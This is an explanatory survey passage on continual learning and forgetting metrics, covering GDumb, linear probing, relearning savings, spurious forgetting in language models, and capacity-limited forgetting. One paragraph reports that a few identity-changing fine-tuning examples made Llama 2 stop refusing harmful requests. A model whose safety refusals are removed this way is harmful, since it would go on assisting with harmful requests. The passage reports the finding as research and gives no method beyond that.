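The hardness result is less informative about practice than the memory result. Knoblauch and colleagues give the example of a linear model that must predict every data point to within $\varepsilon$. The settings that pass form a polytope defined by linear inequalities, and linear programming can find a point in the intersection of many such polytopes in polynomial time, so this example is not hard. The case for hardness in practice therefore rests on the more complicated sets that neural networks produce, which Knoblauch and colleagues expect to be at least as difficult but don't analyse. Unlike the need for memory, any hardness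 of this kind would also affect joint training, which has all the data at once but must still find a setting that passes every task.

Both theorems concern learners that never fail, so they don't limit how high average accuracy can go if a learner fails a few tasks. If two tasks contradict each other, as when the same image must be labelled 6 in one and 9 in the other, no single setting passes both, so no learner is optimal.

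Knoblauch and colleagues use the memory theorem to explain why replay tends to beat penalties on weight changes. Stored examples let the learner treat the whole past as one approximate dataset, and a setting that fits this dataset probably lies in or near the overlap between the tasks' good settings. A penalty instead assumes a shape for that overlap. For example, elastic weight consolidation treats the good settings for an old task as a bowl-shaped region around the last solution. The explanation fits the class-incremental results on Split CIFAR-100, where replay did far better than elastic weight consolidation, but it is only suggestive because the theorem applies to perfect learners and can't be used to rank imperfect ones.

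### A learner that only stores data

If stored data is so valuable, a learner might score well just by storing data. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) built such a learner in *GDumb*, short for "Greedy Sampler and Dumb Learner". The sampler has room for $k$ examples and is designed to keep the same number from each class. If the memory is full when a new class arrives, the sampler deletes random examples from whichever class has the most. With $k = 1{,}000$ and ten classes, it ends up with about 100 images of each.

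GDumb does no other learning while the stream runs. Before a test, it trains a new network from random weights on the stored examples alone. For a task-incremental test, it ignores answers that don't belong to the named task.

Prabhu and colleagues used the same training settings everywhere and compared GDumb with specialised methods on the streams those methods were designed for. The table shows some of the results, in per cent. In the online versions, the specialised methods could train on each new example only once unless it was in their memory. In the offline versions, they could go through each task's data repeatedly.

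| Stream | Stored examples | GDumb | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10, class-incremental, online | 200 | 35.0 | 29.8 |
| Same | 500 | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Same | 1,000 | 61.3 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10, blurred task boundaries, online | 500 | 45.8 | 29.6 |
| CIFAR-100, task-incremental, online | up to 1,105 | 60.3 | 68.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes, then one at a time, offline (mean over stages) | 1,000 to 2,000 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
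| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks, offline (mean over stages) | 2,000 | 45.2 | 63.8 |

GDumb wins clearly on the small online streams. Its worst result is on CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, where its final accuracy was 24.1%, against 46.9% for the best rival, BiC. By the end, GDumb's 2,000 stored images had to cover 100 classes, or 20 images per class. BiC could store as many images, but it could also learn from the full data of each task as it arrived. When the second half of the classes came one at a time instead, BiC scored 47.1%, 11 points behind GDumb, so BiC's advantage depended on how the experimenters divided the stream into tasks.

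Some of GDumb's lead may come from better training. On one task-incremental stream, it beat the best rival by seven points with 9,000 stored images. But it used a different network from its rivals, and it trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another. Some rivals used dropout instead, and others used neither. Prabhu and colleagues caution that the result might have been different with the rivals' networks.

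GDumb also takes little compute if it is tested only once. Training took 60 seconds, compared with 449 for A-GEM and 5,238 for GEM, two replay-based methods that ran on a faster graphics processor. But a system in continuous use would have to retrain every time its memory changed, and filling the accuracy matrix requires training a new network for every row.

GDumb suits average accuracy well because it gives each class an equal share of its memory, and average accuracy counts each task equally. It carries no learned weights from one task to the next, so it can't learn its hundredth task any faster than its first, but re-testing on old tasks doesn't penalise this. Prabhu and colleagues take GDumb's success as a reason to doubt the benchmarks and the progress that researchers had reported on them, and don't claim to have solved continual learning.

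### What later work made of GDumb

Later researchers disagreed about whether GDumb counts as a continual learner. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) calls it surprisingly effective but "not a valid continual learning strategy", because the model starts from scratch for each new task instead of adapting. Others built on it. *Gradient-Matching Coresets for Rehearsal-Based Continual Learning* (2022) uses it to test methods for choosing which examples to store, since the performance of a network trained only on the memory depends directly on how good that choice is. *FETCH* (2024) keeps GDumb's sampler and retraining but compresses the stored examples. It also adds a fixed, pretrained encoder, so only the final classifier has to be retrained.

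A learner can also avoid forgetting without storing any examples. *RanDumb*, by Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), passes the raw pixels through a random transformation, fixed before any data arrive, and trains only a linear classifier on the result, seeing each example once. The random features are crude, but they can't deteriorate because training doesn't change them. On many continual-learning benchmarks, this learner significantly outperformed deep networks that kept adjusting their internal features. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), a later version of the paper, explains that GDumb showed a method could make up for forgetting by training on its latest memory, while RanDumb showed that the features learned during continual training were poor. According to *Random Representations for Continual Learning*, a summary of the study by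 the research group Precog, training a linear classifier on unchanged pretrained features also worked better than most ways of fine-tuning pretrained models.

One response is to give every method the same resources. Lefebvre, Duffner and Lefort (2026), in *CLIMB*, compare methods that learn image features from unlabelled streams. They allow each of the main methods 2,500 stored images and fix the total number of images that go through backpropagation, the step that computes the gradient. They argue that without both limits a method could win just by storing more or training longer. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the final accuracy of their own method rose from 47.4% with 1,000 stored images to 52.9% with 2,500. Doubling the memory to 5,000 made almost no difference, although they had tuned the other settings for 2,500. Equal budgets make the comparison fairer, but the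 re-test still weights all past tasks equally.

### Forgetting scores and learners that never learned

A forgetting score on its own can reward a learner that fails to learn, whereas average accuracy penalises it. A learner C that guesses at random among ten classes gets 10% on every task, both just after training and at the end. Its backward transfer is 0, which is better than A's −5 and B's −47.5. The less a learner has learned, the less its score can fall, which is called a *floor effect*. Accuracy that starts at 10% can drop by at most 10 points, while accuracy that starts at 95% can drop by 95.

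Real comparisons have the same problem, as with CLEAR's score on the Procgen games. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) trained agents on a sequence of five small grid-world tasks, such as finding a key and unlocking a door, then repeated the sequence. Their method, TeLAPA, stores a varied collection of successful policies (rules for choosing actions) for each task and tries several of them as starting points for the next task. TeLAPA had the highest mean success rate of the ten methods but the worst backward transfer.

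They therefore add three measures based on a pass mark, which they set for each task at 90% of the mean best success rate of agents trained on that task from scratch:

- *Coverage* is the fraction of tasks on which the agent reached the pass mark when it first trained on them.
- *Normalised backward transfer* is the relative change in performance, counting only the tasks that the agent had learned.
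- *Threshold retention* is the fraction of tasks still above the pass mark at the end of the sequence.

The table gives averages over 20 runs for six of the methods.

| Method | Mean success | Backward transfer | Coverage | Normalised backward transfer | Threshold retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeLAPA | 0.706 | −0.303 | 0.50 | −0.629 | 0.25 |
| Plain training in sequence | 0.588 | −0.262 | 0.37 | −0.695 | 0.14 |
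| One stored policy per task | 0.525 | −0.054 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.24 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.487 | −0.014 | 0.41 | −0.021 | 0.05 |
| Deep Fourier features | 0.388 | −0.101 | 0.09 | −0.212 | 0.01 |
| Penalty towards initial weights | 0.178 | −0.134 | 0.11 | −0.469 | 0.02 |

The bottom row shows the floor effect most clearly. Training with a penalty towards the initial weights learned only 11% of the tasks, so ordinary backward transfer makes it appear to forget about half as much as plain training, even though its relative loss on the tasks it had learned was large. Normalising also puts TeLAPA slightly ahead of plain training, though the confidence intervals overlap.

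Even after the correction, TeLAPA still forgets a good deal. Storing one policy per task scores far better on both versions of backward transfer, and Lillo and Cheney say that TeLAPA's advantage is that it learns more tasks and recovers them faster when they return. In another task order, TeLAPA and a simplified version of it had the two highest success rates, both above 0.9, but the two worst backward-transfer scores.

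The new measures also have weaknesses. When an agent has learned few tasks, normalised backward transfer averages over very little data. A pass mark can also make a small change in performance look large. Elastic weight consolidation reached the mark on 41% of the tasks and lost only about 2% on those it had learned, but 5% of the tasks were above the mark at the end. Perhaps it had barely reached the mark on many of the tasks it learned.

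A forgetting score can also mislead when performance on old tasks improves. In the experiments of Lefebvre and colleagues, every method had negative forgetting, which means that accuracy on old tasks rose as the stream went on. These are their results on ImageNet-100, in percentage points for forgetting and per cent for final accuracy:

| Method | Forgetting, 20 tasks | Final accuracy, 20 tasks | Forgetting, 50 tasks | Final accuracy, 50 tasks |
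|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinRed | −5.64 | 43.3 | −7.29 | 42.7 |
| SCALE | −4.46 | 33.4 | −2.96 | 31.7 |
| Osiris-R | −4.26 | 42.7 | −2.39 | 39.0 |
| CLA-R | −3.06 | 49.9 | −4.12 | 46.1 |
| CLIMB | −3.06 | 52.9 | −3.66 | 50.3 |
| CLA-E | −1.62 | 51.0 | −1.74 | 46.8 |

With 20 tasks, the three methods with the most favourable forgetting scores have the three lowest accuracies. The pattern is looser with 50 tasks, but MinRed still has by far the best forgetting score and finishes more than seven points behind CLIMB in accuracy. Lefebvre and colleagues explain that a method can improve a lot because it started low. We can roughly estimate starting accuracy from the formula that links average accuracy to backward transfer. If both columns come from the same tests, MinRed's accuracy just after learning each of the 50 tasks averaged about 36%, and CLIMB's about 47%. Reporting this starting accuracy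 next to the forgetting score would make the difference visible.

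## Does a drop on an old test mean that the knowledge is gone?

A fall in accuracy on an old task doesn't always mean that the network has lost what it learned. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers called *features*, and the output layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each possible answer. Suppose someone shuffles the order of the features before they reach the output layer. Each weight now multiplies the wrong number, so the answers are useless, but the features still contain all the information and a new output layer could use it. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* to argue that the usual forgetting scores don't distinguish trivial changes in the features from real losses.

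A low score on an old task can mean that later training destroyed the features the task needs, or that the features survive but the output layer no longer fits them. In either case, a little retraining may restore the ability, so how much retraining the model needs is a separate question from where the damage is.

### Linear probing

*Linear probing* separates damage to the features from damage to the output layer. The tester freezes the earlier layers, discards the output layer, trains a new one on the old task's training data, and measures accuracy on the old task's test data. If $P(i,j)$ is this accuracy on task $j$ after training through task $i$, the *representation forgetting* on task $j$ after the final task $T$ is $P(j,j) - P(T,j)$.

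Davari and colleagues applied the probe to Split CIFAR-100, with the network told at test time which task it was being tested on. The table tracks an 18-layer network's results on task 1, in per cent. The Learning without Forgetting method penalises changes in the network's outputs.

| Method | Accuracy after task 1 | Accuracy after task 10 | Probe accuracy after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
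| Learning without Forgetting | 82.1 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 82.7 | 52.1 | 74.2 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4 | 61.3 | 76.0 |

Plain training finishes 40.5 points behind the larger replay memory in ordinary accuracy, but 11.2 points behind in probe accuracy. When the researchers made the plain network four times as wide, its final accuracy on task 1 stayed at about 21%, but its probe accuracy rose to 70.5%.

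A shorter experiment split CIFAR-10 into two tasks. Training on the second task cut accuracy on the first from about 85% to 64%, but probe accuracy on the last block of layers fell by only 5.7 points. Probe accuracy on the first two blocks rose slightly.

The probe needs the old task's training data, which a continual learner may no longer have. Davari and colleagues therefore tried a method that needs only five images per class, none of which the network had trained on. At the end of the stream, they averaged the features of each class's five images and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. They combined this with a training loss that pulls the features of same-class images together. Average accuracy reached 53.9%, compared with 54.8% for replay with five images per class and 35.5% for plain training.

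### Where the surviving features came from

A good probe score doesn't show that the features came from the old task. A feature that responds to fur or wheels helps with many tasks, so a network can do fairly well on a probe for a task it has never trained on. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, saw this on a stream of 19 tasks, each with five classes of photographs. Probe accuracy on task 6 rose during the first five tasks, while ordinary accuracy on it stayed at chance.

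They therefore divide the loss on a task by the gain from training on it:

$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{later}}}{q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}}}$$

where $q$ is either kind of accuracy on the task, measured just before the network trains on it, just after, and again after some later tasks. In an invented example, ordinary accuracy on a task goes from 20% before training to 84% after it and ends at 26%. Probe accuracy goes from 70% to 86% and ends at 72%. The losses are 58 and 14 points, which look very different, but the network has lost 91% of its gain by one measure and 88% by the other. Hess and colleagues found this pattern in their experiment. Except on the first few tasks, plain training lost nearly all of what it had gained, in the features as well as in the answers.

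The exception for early tasks also has an explanation. Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same stream with one task left out, and compared the two networks' probe accuracy on that task. Just after training on the task, the first network led by 12 to 23 points, depending on the task. By the end of the stream, it led by 0.1 to 2.3 points, and random variation could account for most of that. Training on the other tasks could therefore explain almost all of the first network's remaining accuracy on the omitted task.

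This changes how we should interpret the 64.8% in the table above. The final network does provide useful features for task 1, but we can't tell how many of them came from training on task 1. That may not matter to someone who only wants to reuse the network. For a claim that the network *retained* something, a comparison with a network trained without task 1 is better evidence.

Murata, Toyota and Ohara (2020), in *What is Happening Inside a Continual Learning Model?*, locate the loss more directly. They train a network on a stream of tasks, freeze its layers up to a chosen depth, reset the later layers to random values, and retrain those on the data of all tasks together. They rotate the order of the tasks and average the results so that one hard task doesn't distort them. If the repaired network still does worse than a jointly trained one, the frozen layers have lost something that retraining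 the rest can't replace. On MNIST, only the output layer showed damage. On photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-10, the features were damaged too, more so in deeper layers. Two methods without stored data reduced the damage to deep features but not the forgetting in the network's answers, whereas replay reduced both.

In *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*, Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022) showed the loss using artificial tasks whose correct features they knew. The tasks alternated between two sets of features. The network's units moved towards a set while a task used it and away from it during the next task. Their similarity to the correct features levelled off at about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

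### High accuracy without better features

If the output layer causes much of the drop, a method can raise its average accuracy by repairing that layer alone. Cha, Shim and colleagues looked for this effect in *Is Continual Learning Truly Learning Representations Continually?* (2022). They studied class-incremental learning, where the output layer tends to favour the newest classes because they dominate the training data. They trained networks with several methods on ImageNet-100, split into ten tasks, then retrained each network's output layer on 20 images per class.

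SS-IL, a method designed to correct the bias, had the best accuracy before the final retraining step. Afterwards, plain training and a simple weight penalty overtook it, and SS-IL's features did worst when the researchers transferred them to new tasks. Only a larger memory of old examples clearly improved the features. SS-IL did give more accurate answers before retraining, but that advantage came from a better output layer, and the simpler methods gained more accuracy from the retraining step, which takes little compute.

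Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, found a similar split within replay. They used three image collections, each divided into ten tasks, and varied how much of the old data the memory held, from none to all. A small memory kept probe accuracy high, but the gap between probe and ordinary accuracy closed only when the memory held nearly all the old data. The gap was much smaller when the tester told the model which task each example came from.

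Their explanation is that long training squeezes the features of each class together, so the network maps the few stored images of an old class to almost the same point. Many different boundaries then separate the stored images of two classes perfectly, and the training loss does not favor the one that would also separate the thousands of images outside the memory, whose features are more spread out. As a result, the output layer fits the stored images but misclassifies others from the same classes.

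Networks that started from pretrained weights showed almost no representation forgetting in these tests. But Lanzillotta and colleagues measure the absolute fall in probe accuracy, so Hess and colleagues' objection applies. Pretrained features probably separated many of the classes before the stream began, so the networks would have learned little new that they could forget.

### Learning the task a second time

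A tester can also retrain the learner on the old task and time how long it takes to relearn it. The time saved compared with the first training is called *relearning savings*. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured human memory this way in 1885. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied the idea to neural networks in 1989 and found that the forgetting in McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic experiment looked less severe than the test scores had suggested.

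Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared this measure with retention, the accuracy left on the first task after training on the second. They used four MNIST digits, two per task, and presented the tasks in the order 1, 2, 1, 2. The learner moved to the next phase once its running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps. If the first phase takes 500 steps and the third takes 100, the relearning score is $500/100 = 5$.

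They tested four optimisers, the rules that turn a gradient into a change in the weights. SGD, the simplest, moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Momentum adds a running average of earlier gradients, RMSProp scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, and Adam combines momentum with RMSProp.

RMSProp was far ahead on retention, but SGD was clearly the best at relearning, so a researcher who reported only one of these measures would recommend a different optimiser depending on which one they chose. Adam did poorly on both. On a similar set of clothing images, retention was below 0.1% for all four optimisers, so it couldn't be used to rank them, but relearning times differed in much the same way as on the digits. Two further measures, based on the network's internal activity and on how one training item affects the error on another, gave different rankings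 again. Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting at least retention and relearning together. Their networks were shallow, so the ranking of optimisers may not hold for large ones.

Savings have the same ambiguity as probe accuracy. A network that has learned some digits may learn others faster, even if it remembers nothing specific about those others. The right comparison is a network that trains on task 2 and then on task 1 for the first time. If it learns task 1 as fast as the original network relearns it, the savings come from general practice.

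### Spurious forgetting in language models

Factual questions allow a cleaner test, because learning one person's birthday doesn't reveal anyone else's. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on statements about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They then trained it to answer questions about these people, and after that about 20,000 new ones.

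Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of training on the new people. To find out whether the facts had gone, the researchers took the model at various points in that training, retrained it for one pass on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. The retraining half didn't contain the answers to the test half, so any correct answers had to come from facts already in the weights. After retraining, accuracy was nearly 100% for models taken early in the training on new people and 96% for the model taken at the end. Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*. In their account, the model keeps the knowledge but loses "task alignment", its ability to apply that knowledge to the kind of question it receives.

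Preventing the drop was harder than reversing it. After plain training, the model answered 11% of the old questions correctly, and elastic weight consolidation raised this only to 13%. Freezing the lowest layers raised it to 44%, and replay with a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%. All of these models answered more than 99% of the new questions correctly.

The recovery test used half of the old data, so it shows that the facts survived, but not that a handful of examples would bring them back. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that recovery usually takes only 50 to 100 examples and one to three passes. Zheng and colleagues also describe a chat model, Llama 2, that went from refusing all harmful requests to refusing none after training on ten examples that changed its identity. Training on ten refusals restored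 the refusal rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies, because refusing is a single general behaviour, and a model without safety training might also learn it quickly.

Old answers can even be recovered without changing the weights. Sun, Yang and colleagues (*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, 2024) took questions that models had answered correctly before later training and incorrectly after it. They restored more than 90% of the answers by adding text with no relevant meaning to the prompts. But they searched for the added text separately for each question, using the correct answer or the start of a correct explanation as the target. Some of the tasks have only two or three possible answers, so the search itself may have produced some of the successes. Running the same search on a model that had never learned the tasks would show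 how many.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that hidden and lost knowledge can occur in the same run. They trained a small language model on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers to each question, such as home cities, between the groups, so no answer for A was ever right for B. The model then trained on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half. Its recall of facts about A collapsed, partly recovered although A never reappeared, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of facts about A showed only the slow decline.

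The collapse occurs because the new facts all have answers from B's half. The model learns this shared feature before it learns the individual facts, and the update pushes its internal state for every question, old or new, towards B's answers. The facts about A keep their positions relative to each other, but the new answers now outrank them all. The model also rescales each internal state to a fixed length, so a large common push shrinks the part that identifies the individual person. Once the model starts to learn the new people individually, it needs that part, and further training reverses the push.

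To check this, Palit and colleagues split the change in the model's output scores for each old fact into the average change over similar facts and a remainder specific to that fact. Subtracting the average removed the collapse entirely. The slow decline remained, and it comes from changes in the scores of individual facts, which no shared correction can undo.

They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion weights, on real facts it knew. Recall of these facts collapsed and then recovered when the model trained on invented people with random attributes, but it never recovered when the model trained on real products and their manufacturers. A product's type hints at its manufacturer's type, so the common push stays useful and training doesn't reverse it. Removing the strongest single direction of change from each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, while removing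 a random direction of the same size did nothing. So even when a drop lasts, most of the knowledge can still be there, but hidden. The two kinds of new facts differ in other ways too, and this was only one pretrained model, so the explanation for the missing recovery is less certain than the observed recovery.

### Which measure answers which question

A user who asks an old question gets a wrong answer whether or not the features survive. On Split CIFAR-100, the plainly trained network classified 20.8% of the task 1 images correctly. The 64.8% came from a different classifier, and someone would have to notice the fault and then train that classifier on labelled task 1 data, which they may not have. In the diagnostic system example, the second hospital can't use the first hospital's records. The chat model that stopped refusing harmful requests would keep complying with them until somebody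 repaired it, even if the repair took only a few examples.

Ordinary accuracy is therefore the right measure of how well a learner performs now, but it is a poor guide to whether an engineer should repair a network or train a new one. An engineer who sees only the 20.8% could decide to start again when a new output layer might be enough. The other measures help with that choice, but each needs more data or more training.

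| Question | Measure | What it needs beyond old test data |
|---|---|---|
| Does the learner answer old questions correctly now? | Ordinary accuracy | Nothing |
| Are its features still useful for the old task? | Probe accuracy | Old training data |
| Did it keep features that only the old task taught it? | Probe accuracy compared with a network that skipped the task | Old training data and a second full training run |
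| How fast can it regain the old skill? | Relearning time compared with a network new to the task | Old training data and a second full training run |
| Does it still store particular facts? | Accuracy on facts left out of a brief retraining | Other old facts of the same kind |

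## When does forgetting do no harm?

Even when a network really has lost knowledge, the loss does harm only if something later depends on it. Suppose the network behind the slipping camera can no longer read upright digits and would have to learn them again from scratch. This doesn't affect its accuracy while the camera stays tilted, but if someone straightens the camera next week, the network will misread most of the digits. A re-test on upright digits gives the same low score in both cases.

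### The case for discarding knowledge

Kumar and colleagues argue that a good learner should forget some of what it knows. Their argument has four steps:

1. The aim of a learner is to do well on data still to come.
2. Some of its knowledge won't help with that data, because the world has changed.
3. The learner can store and process only a limited amount.
4. A good learner therefore drops some old knowledge to make room for knowledge that will be more useful.

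Knowledge goes out of date in many applications. A fraud detector no longer needs to recognize a trick that new security measures have made impossible, and questions about repairing an old model of computer become rarer as people replace it.

Whether forgetting does harm depends heavily on how much memory and computation the learner has. With unlimited amounts of both, a learner could store every example and retrain from scratch after each new one, so it would have no reason to forget anything. When they are tightly limited, forgetting can help even when the learner will need the knowledge again. Kumar and colleagues imagine a network that predicts electricity prices in a market with two seasons, each with its own fixed pattern. A large network eventually learns both patterns and can stop learning. A network too small to hold both does better by relearning each pattern when its season arrives,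 much as people relearn how to fill in a tax form every year.

### Average reward under a compute limit

Kumar and colleagues turn this argument into an objective for comparing learners. The best learner is the one with the highest long-run average reward among those that stay within a fixed amount of computation per time step. For a learner that follows policy $\pi$ and receives the rewards $R_1, R_2, R_3$ and so on, one per step, the average is

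$$\bar r(\pi) = \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n\big]}{n}$$

The limit inferior is the lowest level that the running average keeps returning to, so the objective has a definite value even if the average never converges. The form of the compute limit is deliberately unspecified because the bottleneck might be arithmetic, memory or communication between processors.

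Classification is a special case. The learner predicts a label $\hat Y_{t+1}$ for each input before it sees the correct label $Y_{t+1}$, and the reward is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Average reward is then online accuracy, the share of correct answers over the whole stream. In another version, the reward is the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake lowers the reward more than a hesitant one.

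Under this objective, the weight $p_i$ in the weighted sum is the share of future questions that come from task $i$, instead of the $1/T$ that gives average accuracy. A learner can also do well after forgetting something if it relearns fast enough, like a software engineer who picks up a forgotten programming language for a year-long project. It also helps the learner to predict which tasks will return. Questions about ice cream come back every summer, while questions about an elected official tend to fade once the official leaves office.

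Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the objective, a long-run average, is unaffected by any finite stretch of time. A learner that chooses badly for its first 10,000 steps can therefore score the same as one that chooses well from the start. Experiments run for a finite time, so their averages do include the bad stretch.

The same framework gives a definition of forgetting that counts only harmful losses. Let $U_t$ be everything the learner retains after step $t$ and $O_t$ the newest observation, and let $I(A;B\mid C)$ be the information that $B$ gives about $A$ beyond what $C$ already gives. Compare the learner's best possible predictions from $U_t$ with those of a predictor that remembers the whole stream. If the inputs are independent of the past and the statistics of the process have settled, the learner's average shortfall in log reward is

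$$\underbrace{I(\text{future};\,U_{t-1}\mid U_t, O_t)}_{\text{forgetting}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(\text{future};\,O_t\mid U_t)}_{\text{failure to take in new information}}$$

The forgetting term is the information about the future that the learner held a moment ago and can no longer get from its new state or the newest observation. If upright digits never return and knowing them doesn't help with tilted ones, forgetting them adds nothing to this term. However, nobody can compute the term for a real stream without knowing what data will come later.

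### Dividing a small memory

The argument implies that a limited learner must drop something, but not what. In *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025) work out exactly what to drop in a simple prediction problem. The learner tracks several hidden quantities that drift at random around a long-run mean of zero, and it sees only noisy measurements of them. It can retain at most a fixed amount of information about its past observations, and its loss is the squared error of its estimates.

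Let $\lambda_i$ be the amount by which a learner with unlimited memory reduces its squared error on quantity $i$ by using its observations instead of always guessing the long-run mean. If a learner with limited memory uses $b_i$ bits for that quantity, the avoidable error that remains is $\lambda_i\,4^{-b_i}$, so each bit cuts it to a quarter. The best allocation gives bits to the quantities with the largest remaining error, until all the quantities that receive any have the same error left. A quantity whose $\lambda_i$ is below that common level gets no bits.

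Here is an invented example with three quantities and three bits.

| Quantity | Avoidable error with no memory | Bits, best split | Error left | Bits, equal split | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Demand | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wind speed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Total | 20.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.125 |

An equal split gives about twice the error of the best split, even though all three quantities count equally in the loss. The best learner retains no information about wind speed.

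Quantities that change slowly tend to be worth more memory. In one example from Wen and colleagues, 300 quantities form three groups of 100, which keep 99%, 95% and 90% of their value from one step to the next. Their formulas imply that the 90% group should get no memory until the total exceeds about 220 bits. Below that total, observations of this group go out of date too quickly to be worth storing.

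This proves that forgetting can be optimal, but in a setting much easier than most real ones, because the learner knows in advance how each quantity drifts and how noisy its measurements are. A network recognizing digits would have to estimate how soon each piece of knowledge will go out of date, and it could easily discard the wrong piece.

### Do networks actually run out of room?

A network that forgets tasks can often learn the same tasks when they are mixed together, so forgetting isn't necessarily a good use of limited capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested when limited capacity causes forgetting.

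One study trained small language models with six million weights on English text and then on Spanish. Earlier estimates put the capacity of such models at two to four bits per weight, or roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes in total. One model was first trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of English per weight, and another on 17,000, which brought it close to its capacity. During the Spanish training, a penalty discouraged each model from changing its predictions on text it had generated beforehand. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined how much English it lost for a given gain in Spanish.

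Marek and colleagues also required models to reach a fixed level of Spanish. Every model reached that level with a weak penalty but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach it within 100 passes over the data. Among models that started with the same English loss, larger ones forgot less.

Even so, replay made more difference than size. In another experiment, a model with two million weights learned four small tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. The model had room for all four, but plain training wiped out its accuracy on the earlier tasks. Mixing in replay examples, which the model had generated itself, eliminated the forgetting.

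Limited capacity therefore forces a trade-off between old and new skills only when a model is nearly full. Most of these models were tiny, with at most 46 million weights, and the experiments usually involved a single new task. Marek and colleagues also inferred spare capacity from model size and training length rather than measuring stored information directly. But the results weaken one defence of a low re-test score, which is that the network dropped old skills to make room for better ones. An engineer can't assume this unless the network was short of room.

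### An experiment with one returning task

Kumar and colleagues tested their argument on a version of Permuted MNIST that shuffles the labels in each task as well as the pixels, so the correct label for every image of a 3 might become 5. There are 100 permutations. The first is used for every other task and the rest appear once each, so the stream runs P1, P2, P1, P3, P1, P4 and so on.

Each permutation has only 400 images. At every time step, 16 of them arrive, and the learner takes one gradient step on those and 16 more from its replay memory. Over the 2,000 steps of a task, each image arrives about 80 times, enough for the learner to reach 100% accuracy. The experimenters chose the learning rate on a separate stream of 100 other permutations, then restarted the learners from scratch and averaged the results over three random seeds. They scored online accuracy and gave every learner the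 same number of gradient steps.

**Forgetting a task does almost no harm if the task never returns.** One learner could store 1,000,000 examples and another 1,000. After training moved on from the second permutation, the learner with the small memory quickly lost its accuracy on that permutation, while the one with the large memory kept it. Their online accuracy was still similar.

The small memory was better suited to this stream than its size suggests. Both learners used reservoir sampling, which keeps a uniform random sample of everything seen so far. Since the first permutation makes up half the stream, about 500 of the 1,000 stored examples would come from it, and by the end only about five from each of the others. The learner could therefore keep practising the one task that returned, so the comparison mainly measures the harm from forgetting the other 99 tasks rather than the first.

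**Forgetting the returning task lowered online accuracy only slightly when tasks were long.** A third learner had the large memory, but emptied it and reset its network to new random weights after each task, so it had to learn the first permutation from scratch every time. With 20,000 steps per task, its online accuracy was only slightly below that of the learner that never reset. With 2,000 steps, the gap was larger.

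These two learners would get very different scores on a re-test. If the resetting learner gets 100% on the newest permutation and guesses at random among ten labels on the other 99, its average accuracy over the 100 permutations is about 11%.

**Resetting worked better in very small networks.** The experiments so far used two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, about 1.8 million weights. Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100, 25 and 10 units per layer and 20,000 steps per task. As the networks shrank, resetting went from a slight disadvantage to an advantage. At 10 units per layer, about 8,000 weights, the learner that never reset became less accurate as the stream went on. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to a loss of plasticity in a network too small both to remember everything and to keep learning.

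A rough calculation supports the idea that the smallest network was full. Storing one of ten labels for each of 400 images takes about 1,300 bits. If the estimate of two to four bits per weight carried over from language models, 8,000 weights would have room for the labels of perhaps 12 to 24 permutations out of 100. (Images of the same digit resemble each other, so the true requirement is probably lower.)

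But besides clearing out old knowledge, resetting gives the network fresh weights, which may learn more easily than weights already trained on earlier tasks. It also empties the replay memory, so all 32 images in each gradient step come from the current task, whereas nearly half of the other learner's images come from old tasks. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. Testing a learner with fresh weights and a full memory, or one with old weights and an empty memory, would help show which effect matters. The resets are also timed to the task changes, which wouldn't be possible on a stream without marked boundaries.

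### What relearning costs

The difference between short and long tasks follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that relearning a task takes $s$ steps, during which accuracy is on average $d$ points below its full level, and that the task then lasts $L$ steps in total. If $L$ is at least $s$, each return costs

$$\frac{d \times s}{L}$$

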